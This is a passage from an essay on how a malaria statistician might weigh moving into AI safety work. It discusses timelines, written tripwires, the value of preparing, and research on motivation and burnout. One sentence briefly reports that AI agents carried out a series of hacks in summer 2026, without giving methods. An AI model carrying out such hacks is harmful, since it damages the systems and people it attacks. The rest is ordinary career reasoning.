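*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, made the case for preparation in July 2014. It starts from what Ord calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might find out that a different risk mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. If she had waited, she could have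 chosen her work with more knowledge and wasted less effort.

Ord thinks some kinds of work are worth more when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from changing course sooner. A degree is more useful at 25 than at 55 because there are more years left to use it. Recruiting also compounds, and he suggests that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that people can't do in parallel, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. He is least sure how much this last point matters.

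Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The median expert on the forecasting panel gives 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century, which is about 24 years away. On that forecast, Ord's advice holds up well, and the statistician has time to build career capital. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the danger is near enough to see fairly clearly and there is little time for a degree to become useful, so Ord's reasoning favours working on the problem directly. He expected the best career advice to change as the risk got closer, from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

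Holden Karnofsky made a related appeal in *Call to Vigilance*, published in September 2021 as the last in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He thought there were many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm, so he asked readers to take whatever actions were clearly good and otherwise to get into a better position to help when the time came. They could learn about AI and policy, move their careers closer to the problem when they had the chance, and meet other people who were worried about it.

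He also asked them to fill in a form. He often needed a particular kind of person in his day job, and he thought a major difficulty would be knowing who was out there. In 2024 he added a link to a newer census run by 80,000 Hours, which planned to contact people when a suitable job came up.

At the time, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. Vigilance made sense for a reader who probably had decades and didn't know which actions would help. But he didn't explain how to recognise when to act, so a reader could keep preparing until it was too late.

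### What does a month's delay cost?

Claire Zabel, whose team at Coefficient Giving looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, thinks the time to act has come. As Rodriguez reports her argument, if only a year is left and it takes three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, a person who starts today has nine useful months. If she waits a month, she has eight, so she loses about 11% of the good she could still do.

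The loss depends heavily on how much time is left:

| Time left | Useful months if she starts today | Share lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 11% |
| 2 years | 21 | 5% |
| 5 years | 57 | 2% |
| 20 years | 237 | 0.4% |

Few people are certain the first row applies to them. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If someone thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she has only a year, and that she would lose almost nothing by waiting otherwise, a month's delay loses her about 3% on average. That is a good reason not to put off a job application, but it hardly justifies resigning in a panic.

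Three months may also be too short. *How I made my career choices* describes one researcher who spent about a year and a half learning and testing different kinds of work on the way into AI safety. If only a year is left, someone who needs that long will have no time for useful work, whether she starts today or next month. Zabel's calculation is therefore most persuasive for people who can switch quickly. It also applies best to work that produces results quickly, and Zabel thinks most people should be influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move fast, or doing safety research with early results.

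Preparing now can leave more time to help, because it shortens the switch to a new job. Suppose a good job appears when six months are left. If the statistician still needs three months to become useful, she has three months to help. If she has already done most of the learning and needs only one more month, she has five. So even someone who can't leave her job now has a reason to prepare if she thinks time is short.

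### Should she plan for a short future or a long one?

A common argument for concentrating on short timelines is that if AI arrives in 2027, the work has to happen now, whereas if it arrives in 2045, people can do the rest later. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem if AI comes soon, so each of them matters more. We also have a better idea of which companies and methods will be involved if it comes soon.

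But he also notes that many people in the field are still junior and would have much more influence in 2040. International agreements may need many steps in sequence, and a movement takes time to double in size. Some long-term work therefore has to start now too.

Two people who agree about when AI will arrive could still make opposite plans, because two of the considerations in Delaney's summary depend on how pessimistic a person is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should concentrate on futures where AI arrives unusually soon, since most of the danger probably lies there. If she thinks catastrophe is very likely, it may already be too late to prevent it in those futures, and she might achieve more by preparing for one in which there is time to succeed.

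*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to quantify part of this. It separates the probability of a future from *leverage*, the amount of good a person could do if that future came about. For someone trying to prevent AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Two researchers estimated that this value would be higher if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. One put the difference at roughly 30% and the other at roughly 50%.

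On the higher figure, someone who thinks the two dates equally likely and could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if she could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year. The two researchers admit that they might have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model, or on a different day.

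The statistician is not a funder and doesn't know the field well. The extra 30 to 50% also matters much less to her if, as in her estimate of 400, she counts only the deaths of people alive today. Her choice depends mostly on when she could reduce the risk more. By 2035 she might have eight years of experience. But Forethought says the effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at those rates it would be two to six times as large by then, so people might need her less.

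*Timelines to what* recommends that anyone deciding whether to take a degree consider the whole range of possible dates, not just the middle one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the statistician could start AI work now and do one unit of good a year, or train for two years and then do two units a year. If the decisive period ends in one year, starting now does one unit of good and training does none. If it ends in ten, starting now does 10 and training does 16. On average, training does more good unless she thinks the chance that only a year is left is above 86%.

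But this treats every year as equally important. *Timelines to what* also suggests giving more weight to the years when people will make the most important decisions. If the one-year future is so neglected, and its decisions so important, that a year's work there is worth five times as much, she should start now as long as she thinks that future is more than about 55% likely. Lifland and colleagues might put it that high, but the median expert on the forecasting panel certainly wouldn't.

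She can avoid some of this by preferring preparation that is useful either way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the same preference in policy in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current American presidency, but had so far advocated only measures that would be useful whether it came soon or late. He was no longer sure that this was enough. For a person with a full-time job elsewhere, such preparation still seems a good place to start, because it takes less effort than passing a law.

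### What does readiness consist of?

She needs to follow the field closely enough to know which organisations do work like hers, what they are trying to measure and why the last attempt was hard. If her knowledge is out of date, she may misjudge her own chances. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, found AI safety unappealing in the early 2010s because so much of it was abstract theory that he doubted would matter. A decade later there was plenty of practical work that suited him. He might have missed it if he had kept judging the field by his first impression.

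*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (August 2026) advises people who fund other causes to spend some of their time learning to use the latest AI systems in their own work. The statistician can do this without taking much time away from malaria research. If she has an AI system check her code or draft the analysis of a bed-net trial, she learns where it makes mistakes, and she may save enough time to make up for some of what she spends preparing.

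She should build skills she can take to other work. Ord points out that flexible resources, such as money and political influence, are less vulnerable to nearsightedness because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter. In malaria research, she could volunteer for the tasks most like AI evaluation, such as estimating an effect when half the records are missing, or checking another team's results when that team would prefer a different answer. This work would also help with malaria. Another certificate in machine learning would probably add less, since she already suspects she would make a poor engineer.

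Savings would let the statistician leave her job quickly or accept a short contract. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats a career change as a gamble and uses the example of Alice, a senior software engineer with six months of living costs saved. Alice loses money and momentum with each month out of work. With the same savings, the statistician could take a three-month trial and still have three months to find another job.

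She has to keep the money where she can get at it, which rules out most pensions. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, hasn't paid into his American retirement account for a decade and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. Someone who is less sure would be taking a serious risk by copying him, because even a 50% chance of catastrophe leaves a 50% chance of needing a pension.

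Contacts may matter most, since employers in this field rely heavily on people they know. The post for grantmakers recommends that people inside and outside AI socialise more, so that they can use each other's networks in a "March 2020 moment" for AI policy. In March 2020, governments suddenly needed experts on pandemics and had little time to find ones they didn't already know. The statistician could keep in touch with two or three people she met during her search and send them something useful twice a year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research is now attracting interest in ordinary computer science departments, so she could also look beyond the usual organisations.

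One commenter on the post for grantmakers asked why people who have become convinced that powerful AI is coming soon would stay in their present jobs and merely prepare. This is a fair question for anyone who hasn't looked for a way to switch. The statistician can answer that she has looked, and that she is unsure about the dates, but this answer will become less convincing if the evidence changes.

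### Three tripwires

A *tripwire* is an event, fixed in advance, that makes a person reconsider or change what she does. She should write it down while she is calm, along with what she will do if it happens. The statistician might choose these:

1. If an organisation advertises for a statistician to test AI systems or measure AI progress, and doesn't insist on experience in the field, she applies within two weeks.
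2. If METR, or another independent group with access to a leading company's data, estimates that the company is improving its AI at least 2.5 times as fast as a year earlier, she asks for three months' leave and repeats her search full-time.
3. If by the end of 2028 nobody in the field has used her work or asked for more of it, she stops preparing and gives the time back to malaria research.

A threshold of two for the second tripwire would have been crossed before the statistician wrote it down, because METR's best guess for Anthropic in October 2026 was that progress was already about twice as fast. A threshold of ten might leave her less time than the switch takes, which by Zabel's reasoning would make the tripwire useless. This tripwire also depends on companies continuing to let independent groups see their data. If they stopped, she might hear nothing while progress sped up, so she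 should review her plan every six months even if no tripwire has been triggered.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a good reason to act on events rather than on the latest forecast. She argues that most updates to timelines don't affect what a person with a strong plan should do, and that a plan upset by every small update is probably too fragile to be worth following (Elmore, 2025). This argument suits her position, since she had already decided that the risk was high enough to demand a pause. But anyone who reconsiders her career after each new forecast will have little time left for work. With written tripwires, the statistician can read the forecasts without reconsidering her career each time.

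The actions should be small enough that the statistician will take them. Rodriguez mentions Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety and says the size of the decision kept him stuck for two years. He recommends starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading. She can act on "apply within two weeks" on an ordinary day, whereas "change careers if things get serious" would leave her with the whole decision still to make.

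### What is a day a week worth?

One day a week is a fifth of her working time. If she spends that day on preparation for three years, she will avert 24 deaths over that period instead of 30.

In return, she might get a job that she would otherwise have missed. Her original estimate was that three years in a useful role would avert an expected 4,000 deaths, which shrank to 400 because she had only a 10% chance of getting one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a suitable opening appears in the next three years, and that preparation raises her chance of taking it from 5% to 25%. On average it would come midway through, so she would have only half the time to use it. The gain from preparing is then:

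$$0.30 \times (0.25 - 0.05) \times 4{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} = 120$$

That is 20 times the loss from preparing. Taking the job would also mean leaving her malaria research, but preparing makes this only 6 percentage points more likely, so it adds less than one death to the loss on average.

All of these figures are invented, so it's worth seeing what happens if they are too optimistic:

| What changes | Deaths averted by preparing |
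|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| The chance of a suitable opening is 10% | 40 |
| Preparation raises her chance of taking it from 1% to 5% | 24 |
| Three years in the role would avert 400 deaths, not 4,000 | 12 |
| All three | 0.8 |

With any one of these mistakes, the benefit of preparing would still outweigh the 6 deaths it leads to, but with all three, preparing would be a waste of time. The 25% is probably the most doubtful figure, because fellowships such as MATS accept few applicants. The statistician is unlikely to have a one-in-four chance of any job unless the people hiring have already seen her work. If she spends her day a week reading on her own, she should use the figure of 24.

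The calculation also assumes that the job would do good. If it had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the 120 would fall to 2.4, and she would need about a 52.5% chance of helping to break even. This may be too pessimistic, because preparation should make it easier to tell a good opening from a harmful one, and she can always turn a job down.

The search still comes first, because she valued an immediate attempt at 400. If that attempt fails, she can prepare for one year rather than committing to three. A year of preparation means about two fewer deaths averted, and by the end of it she will know whether anyone has started replying to her emails.

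### Helping without changing jobs

She can also do some good before any opening appears. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, recommends that people who can't switch jobs start by telling friends and colleagues candidly that they are worried. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as one of their most important issues. People take cues from those they trust, so a colleague may take the risk more seriously after hearing about it from a cautious statistician than from a campaigner.

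Wiblin also recommends contacting elected representatives. In surveys of American congressional staff, more than 90% said that a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff reports about their own offices are weaker evidence than a change in votes. Still, on most issues offices hear from almost nobody, and a letter takes an evening. He advises constituents to write the letter themselves, make one specific request and follow up about every six months.

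A protest can have a tripwire too. MIRI is collecting names for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up. People who sign don't have to worry about marching almost alone, and they give up nothing unless enough others sign.

Donations are harder to judge. Alexander thinks large donors have already covered most of the obvious projects, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates for office, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. The statistician would have to be eligible to give, since American law bars most foreigners from donating to candidates. A candidate may be worth supporting over other causes, but she should have some reason to think so before she gives. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved through bed nets, $1,000 for a candidate means giving up nearly a fifth of a life saved.

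### From a hobby to a profession

A side project can lead to full-time work. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, took up AI safety as a hobby in 2019, in the little time left over from a full-time job and two young children. He looked for ways to do it at work and considered joining a colleague's project on uncertainty in machine learning, but dropped the idea. Instead he read and commented on LessWrong, followed an odd line of thought that led him to teach himself neuroscience, and made enough progress to win a grant for full-time independent research.

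Byrnes believes he did dramatically better this way than if he had found an AI safety job at the start. A paid project has to be important and also something an employer will fund immediately, and insisting on both usually means compromising on each. He had seen this as a graduate student who wanted to invent better solar cells. Two of his papers from that time have been cited about 1,400 and 500 times, though he thinks the projects had no chance of producing cheaper or better cells. But he also wrote some simulation code, which he tidied up in his spare time and put online, and researchers at two or more solar companies have used it.

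An absorbing day job can slow progress on AI safety, though. When Byrnes worked on sensors for self-driving cars, which he cared about, he thought about them in the shower and his AI safety hobby slowed down. When his employer moved him to military navigation, which didn't excite him, he thought about AI safety instead and made faster progress. The statistician cares a great deal about malaria and would probably spend her idle moments thinking about it, so she may need a fixed day for AI more than someone who is bored at work.

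Irpan took a more conventional route, moving to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind in 2024 after eight years in robotics. He had followed the field for some time, expected some of his experience to transfer, and believed he had enough of a safety net if the move went badly. A colleague who stayed in robotics argued that research rewards specialists. Irpan agreed that this counted against leaving, but thought that if he was serious about switching, he should do it early because rebuilding expertise takes time. He had put the chance of AI wrecking everything at only about 2%, but considered that high enough to deserve attention. He said he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled.

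Unlike the statistician, he was already an AI researcher and could change teams without leaving the company. His case is a better guide to the value of following a field before joining it than to her chances of getting in.

Both men succeeded, but a hobby can drag on for years without success. Someone who read a draft of Byrnes's argument for hobbies objected that it is often hard to tell when a side project has failed, because the person is never trying very hard and so a lack of success always seems excusable. The reader knew several people who had put huge amounts of time into projects that were going nowhere, and suspected that if they had tried full-time, they would have rightly given up and tried something else.

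Byrnes said they should just stop. Nobody is paying for a hobby, so nobody can object if you drop it, and AI safety was the fifth hobby he had pursued intensely for years. But it's hard to judge when to stop if you have a tempting half-finished project. The statistician should therefore divide hers into pieces that each take about three months and are meant for particular readers, like the project in her search. If two pieces in a row get no useful response, she should change the project. If that doesn't help, she can reconsider at the end of 2028, the date already in her diary.

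## How can enthusiasm last when the stakes are high and the results are hard to see?

The statistician accepts the arguments about AI, but when she's in the shower she thinks about bed nets, and she has to push herself to read about AI models. She wonders whether that is a reason to stay where she is, and whether anyone can keep going for years at work they chose out of duty.

### Does it matter if the work bores her?

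On her original figures, a lack of interest in AI work hardly matters. If boredom halved her output, she would avert an expected 200 deaths instead of 400, compared with 30 through malaria research. Her output would have to fall to 7.5% of normal before the two were equal. But if she has already cut the 400 to 60 because she distrusts it, the two are equal at 50% of her normal output, and many people work at half speed when they are bored.

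Boredom can also do damage in several places at once. Suppose it halves her output, halves her chance of getting a useful role because employers notice her lack of interest, and makes her quit after one year instead of three:

$$400 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 33$$

That ignores any good she does after quitting, but it wipes out nearly all of the advantage.

Halving output may also reduce its value by much more than half. One person preparing for a career in alignment theory calculated that if important work does 1,000 times as much good as other work, and dislike halves a person's productivity, the important work still does 500 times as much good. The same writer then doubted the answer, because most of the value in research may come from a few exceptional results. If value grew with the fourth power of output, for example, halving the malaria researcher's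 output would reduce the 400 to 25, and she should stay in malaria research. Nobody knows the right power, but it is probably higher for inventing a new line of research than for checking somebody else's data. A bored person can still check data by following a procedure, but a researcher without one has to notice something odd and care enough to pursue it.

The evidence from ordinary jobs is less dramatic. Psychologists measure people's interests by asking which activities they like, then compare the answers with what their job involves. *Interest Congruence and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2017) pooled decades of such studies and found a correlation of about 0.3 between this fit and performance. An earlier review (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of only about 0.14 between scores on interest questionnaires and performance. If the correlation is 0.3,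 we would expect someone whose interests fit the job worse than 84% of workers' do to perform at about the 38th percentile. That is a handicap, but a much smaller one than producing 7.5% of normal output. However, most people in these studies had chosen their jobs, and few did open-ended research.

They also measure how much people like activities, which is different from caring about a cause. The statistician cares about children with malaria, but she spends her days looking for flaws in data. If she enjoys that for its own sake, a job checking AI experiments might suit her better than her feelings about AI suggest.

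All this treats her feelings only as something that affects her output. Williams would object that a commitment she has built her life around deserves respect, whatever it does to her productivity.

### Can she learn to care?

The writer who made the productivity calculation used to believe that people could make themselves excited about many things, because excitement comes mostly from being good at something, acting excited about it, and believing it matters. The writer is now less confident of this, having found it harder than expected to get excited about something new, and hard even to want to.

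That is one person's experience, but the statistician can test it on her trial project. If skill produces interest, she should find the work more absorbing in the last week than in the first. If she has become competent and still dreads opening the file, more practice probably won't help.

Some people stay in the field for years without feeling enthusiastic. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (existential risk) describes a respected professional whose work on existential risk didn't motivate them at a gut level the way poverty and animal welfare did. The essay recommends paying attention to such doubts, naming them and talking about them. Its practical reason is that someone who uses arguments to overrule their gut is unlikely to keep track of what matters in the small decisions of a working day. Its other reason is that the gut may be right, in which case everybody would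 benefit from hearing why.

One reader who works on animal suffering had talked with people in AI safety about a dozen times and still didn't feel that AI deserved more of the reader's energy. When the reader wrote down why, the reluctance turned out to rest on an argument that people care so little about animals that a future under human control might not be better than one without it. One can dispute that argument, but motivational advice wouldn't answer it.

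A critic thought the effective altruism community encourages far too much of this, and compared it to rage therapy, in which people scream and hit things in the mistaken belief that it gets rid of their anger. Remembering that doubts about existential risk are normal, and getting on with the job, is good advice for somebody who has already examined a doubt and keeps returning to it, but the statistician hasn't examined hers yet.

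Another reader moved from climate work to AI because of a terrible feeling that humanity was falling apart and hardly anybody was trying to stop it. This reader thinks there is a case for working on whatever gives you that feeling, because you will be more effective and have better mental health. If everyone did this, some problems would have far too few people working on them. Nobody has ever seen human extinction, so most people know the danger only through arguments, whereas they don't need to be persuaded that a sick child matters. A weak feeling about AI is therefore good evidence of how the statistician would experience the work, but not of how important it is.

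### Excitement and dread

In a forum discussion about people who struggle to get into alignment research, one participant distinguished those who find the work exciting from those who do it out of a vague sense of obligation. People in the first group might improve with time, and if they find the work fulfilling, so much the better. The participant worried about the second group, whose anxiety pushes them into careers that don't suit them.

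Somebody replied that the obligation consists of two specific thoughts: the world is going to burn, and I'm not good enough to stop it. A person who believes both feels that a day off with her family is a betrayal, because the whole future depends on preventing a catastrophe. Even a day at work feels like a failure to her, because someone more talented would have achieved more.

Dread gets people's attention, and it may be an accurate response to the evidence. One reader of the essay on nagging doubts finds existential risk more motivating than malaria by imagining that the world had ended and they had done nothing. But dread doesn't help people decide what to do. After AI agents carried out a series of hacks in summer 2026, some people in the field began saying the endgame had started, and one observer feared that somebody in despair would do something drastic and counterproductive.

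Excitement can be just as unreliable if it depends on being early to a problem. One person left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 to spend a year learning alignment research on a grant, partly because the work seemed extremely important and almost nobody had noticed it. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon even their mother was talking about AI. Rejection letters mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job. This person wanted more people to work on the problem, but admitted that a vain part of them saw only more competition. The problem was no less important than before, so the excitement must have come partly from being early.

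Enthusiasm can also lead people towards harm. Making an AI model more capable is fascinating work with quick results, so someone who follows their enthusiasm may drift into it. The safest kind of enthusiasm for the statistician is probably interest in a particular question, provided she has checked separately that it is worth answering.

### Meeting somebody the work helps

She can visit a clinic if she works in malaria research. Psychologists have tested whether meeting the people they help keeps workers motivated. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied 39 paid callers who phoned a university's alumni to ask for donations. Some of the money funded scholarships, but the callers never met the recipients.

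Seventeen callers spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student and another five asking him about his courses and plans. Twelve others read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten carried on as usual. The organisation recorded each caller's results for one week before the intervention and for one week a month after it:

| Group | Minutes on the phone, before and after | Donations raised, before and after |
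|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108, then 261 | $186, then $503 |
| Read his letter | 143, then 147 | $252, then $254 |
| Neither | 120, then 179 | $232, then $261 |

This is a very large effect for a five-minute conversation, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Which callers met the student depended on their shifts. Complete phone records covered only 33 of the 39 callers, and those who met the student had started with the lowest averages. Callers who had no contact with the student also increased their time on the phone, by about half. Those who met the student increased theirs more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The difference in money raised was clearer.

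Later work found an effect in the same direction. In a 2013 experiment by Nicola Bellé, nurses at an Italian public hospital did better at assembling surgical kits after contact with someone who would benefit from them.

Two laboratory experiments by Grant and colleagues suggest why contact works. In the first, 30 students edited job-application letters that supposedly belonged to a student called Eric. Those who had first made small talk with an actor playing Eric spent 31 minutes on the task, compared with 24 for the others, apparently because they felt more strongly that they were helping him. In the second experiment, with 122 students, the actor neither spoke nor smiled. His presence alone could still make people work longer, but the effect depended on whether Eric needed the job to stay in college or only wanted spending money.

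The statistician can't meet anyone like the scholarship student in Grant's experiment, because if AI safety work succeeds, a catastrophe doesn't happen and nobody can identify the people it would have killed. But she can meet a user of her work, such as an official who has to decide whether a company's safety report is credible. That is closer to Grant's experiment than reading about the future of humanity, which resembles the letter that had no effect. Unlike a beneficiary, a user can also tell her what is wrong with the work.

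But contact can also give someone lasting enthusiasm for a project that achieves nothing, which lets the failure continue unnoticed. The callers worked harder even though they learned nothing about whether another hour on the phone did much good, and Eric's editors felt more useful after chatting about sport and the weather. The statistician should therefore ask her official what decision the estimate changed before she takes encouragement from the thanks.

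### The people she can't help

Thinking about everyone at risk can lower your enthusiasm, even though meeting one of them might raise it. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) argue in *Pseudoinefficacy* that people enjoy helping less when they are aware of others they can't help. They call this illusion of being ineffective *pseudoinefficacy*, because being unable to help everyone doesn't reduce the good you do for the person you help.

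In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students received 70 kronor and a request from the charity Save the Children. Some read about one hungry child and offered 26.5 kronor on average. Others read about two children, learned that their money would go to only one of them, and offered 20.2 kronor on average, about a quarter less.

In a larger online experiment, 543 Americans rated the "warm glow" they would expect from donating, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 55 for helping one child, 51 when the page also showed one child they couldn't help, and 47 when it showed six they couldn't help. The effect is small compared with the variation between individuals, whose ratings had a standard deviation of over 30 points. It also didn't appear in one comparison, where people who first saw two children they could help and one they couldn't expected a glow of 60, slightly more than for the two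 children alone.

Another experiment is more relevant to people who follow AI news. Showing six unpleasant pictures beside the child reduced the glow, even though the pictures, such as one of a shark, had nothing to do with hunger. Six neutral shapes didn't reduce it. So bad feelings from any source can spoil the pleasure of doing something useful. If this carries over to work, a person who reads predictions of doom for an hour before she starts may enjoy her own small contribution less, even though she has learned nothing that makes it less valuable.

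It is uncertain how far the findings of Västfjäll and colleagues apply outside their experiments. They measured donations only in their first experiment, and they point out that guilt and other bad feelings can also make people give. Their procedure came from an earlier study in which people gave less to a starving child after learning about millions of others. When Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to repeat that earlier study in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they didn't find its central effect, that people give more to an identified victim than to a statistic.

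The finding applies most directly to the statistician's present job. She averts perhaps ten malaria deaths a year out of hundreds of thousands. If that makes her work feel futile, she is mistaken, because those ten people are alive whatever happens to the others. She can't dismiss the same feeling about AI work so easily, because she probably will make no difference there. If the size of the stakes persuades her to do it anyway, she will have to find her daily satisfaction elsewhere.

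### Do high stakes make people work better?

Enormous stakes don't necessarily help people perform better. In *Large stakes and big mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) paid volunteers to do various tasks, for amounts that ranged from small to very large compared with their usual earnings. With some important exceptions, people did worse when the reward was very high.

Ariely and colleagues ran the experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at the University of Chicago and in rural India, where very large rewards are cheaper to offer. In India the top prize for a single game was 400 rupees, close to what a typical villager spent in a month. At MIT, when the prize was ten times as large, students did worse at a task that involved adding numbers but were faster at pressing keys, which needed effort but no thought.

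A later experiment found a milder effect. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either nothing, a normal payment or a very large one for avoiding four well-known errors of reasoning, such as relying too much on intuition. The tasks were different from those in the earlier study, so this wasn't a repeat of it. The largest payments made students take 40% longer to answer. Their answers got no worse, but improved only slightly or not at all.

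Both studies lasted minutes and used money, while the statistician would face moral stakes for years. They don't show how that would feel, but they give her no reason to think that reminding herself of 8 billion lives would improve her code. If anything, she should think about the stakes when she chooses a project and not while she works on it. An AI safety researcher who can't stop thinking about extinction may take longer over every decision and still make the same mistakes.

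### Small wins

In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that when people describe a social problem on a massive scale, they become too agitated to think well and can't see anything they are able to do. He recommended pursuing small wins, which are concrete, finished results of moderate importance. In one of his examples, gay rights campaigners persuaded the Library of Congress to stop filing books on homosexuality under abnormal sexual relations. That didn't end discrimination, but it was a visible victory that attracted allies and that opponents had little reason to fight.

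Weick chose cases that support his essay's argument. Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer later studied how progress affects mood, using nearly 12,000 diary entries by 238 people who worked on creative projects at seven companies (*The Power of Small Wins*, 2011). Participants made some progress on 76% of their best days and had a setback on 13% of them. They had a setback on 67% of their worst days. Even minor steps could make a large difference to how participants felt.

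Diaries can't show whether progress improves people's mood or whether people in a good mood get more done, or notice more of what they have done. Both directions are plausible. Of all these findings, this one is the easiest to apply to research with no visible beneficiary, because a person can see that an analysis is finished without knowing whether it will save anyone.

Whether small wins matter depends on the problem. If many partial measures would each make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely, a person who completes one of them has achieved something. If only a fundamental breakthrough would help, she might enjoy many small wins and contribute nothing. Wentworth's imaginary researcher Bob works on an easy problem because it keeps producing results, so he often has good days.

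The statistician can guard against this by choosing wins that show whether her work matters. Finishing a draft doesn't show that, because the draft could be useless. A better goal is to find out by Friday which of three numbers an official would use. Learning that the official wants none of them would be disappointing, but it should also count as a win because it saves her months. She already knows from malaria research that a well-run trial is good work even when the vaccine turns out to be useless.

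### Guilt and the state of the world

In his 2013 post *Excited Altruism*, Karnofsky, who then ran GiveWell, wrote that he was excited by the chance to do a great deal of good, much as other people are excited about a hobby, and wanted to do it as well as possible. Singer had made many readers feel they were failing in a duty, but Karnofsky said he wasn't motivated by guilt or obligation.

This is an attractive attitude, and it probably lasts better than guilt, but it gives a person who isn't excited no reason to act. A passer-by ought to help a drowning child whatever mood he is in, and many useful tasks in AI safety, such as checking whether a company kept its promises, are unlikely to excite anybody. Karnofsky was describing what motivated him and his colleagues, which doesn't show what anyone ought to do. Someone can believe she has a duty to help and still look for a way of helping that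 she enjoys.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a more detailed case against guilt in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays he began in 2015. He compares guilt to a threat, which is useful only if you rarely have to carry it out. If you feel terrible every Sunday about the work you didn't do, and the next week goes the same way, the guilt isn't changing anything. He suggests treating the pattern as a practical problem and working out what sets it off. For instance, the statistician might find that she avoids her AI project only on days when she has already spent eight hours at a screen, and she could move the project to Saturday morning.

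Soares also advises people to detach their "grim-o-meter", which means no longer matching their mood to the state of the world, though many people feel it would be frivolous to be cheerful while humanity is in danger. Moods are useful for responding to changes close at hand, and a mood that stays grim for as long as the world is in danger won't help you notice that today's meeting went badly or that you need some sleep. C. S. Lewis made a related point in 1948 when he wrote that if the atomic bomb came, people should be working, teaching, playing tennis and bathing the children when it did.

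Staying motivated doesn't require optimism. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally didn't believe current research was on track to solve alignment. They were working on it anyway, so hope of success can't be the only thing that keeps people in the field.

Somebody who separates her mood from the danger might stop acting as if the danger were real. One person who wants more psychological support for AI safety workers thinks this happens, and sees some people carrying on with business as usual and not pushing hard enough, alongside others who push themselves too hard. The written tripwires from the statistician's plan are useful here because she can use them to decide when to do more without having to be frightened.

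Soares's most controversial advice is to believe things that aren't true. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he described believing, in one part of his mind, that he could do anything, while knowing that he couldn't. He thought this helped him attempt hard problems and work with more energy. He may be right, and Hamming's praise of courage supports the idea. But the statistician's value lies in noticing when people believe something because they want to. If she practises false confidence in her abilities, she may also start to overestimate what the work achieves. She could get some of the benefit more safely by acting for three months as if the project will work, and setting a date to check whether it has.

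### How common is burnout?

The best recent figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website ClearerThinking.org. Rodriguez (2026) discussed the results with him in an interview recorded that June. As he and Rodriguez explained to listeners of 80,000 Hours, the survey covered people who work on important but neglected problems, including existential risk, factory farming and building the effective altruism community. About 80 people answered:

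| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

Just over half said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but had trouble resting and staying motivated.

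People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. Even if they weren't, a sample of 80 leaves the burnout figure uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and the survey wasn't only about AI. It also can't show that the danger of extinction causes burnout. In a *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, most of whom don't see their subject as an extinction risk, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental-health concerns related to their work. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) also reports record burnout among tech workers, although that survey is only in its second year.

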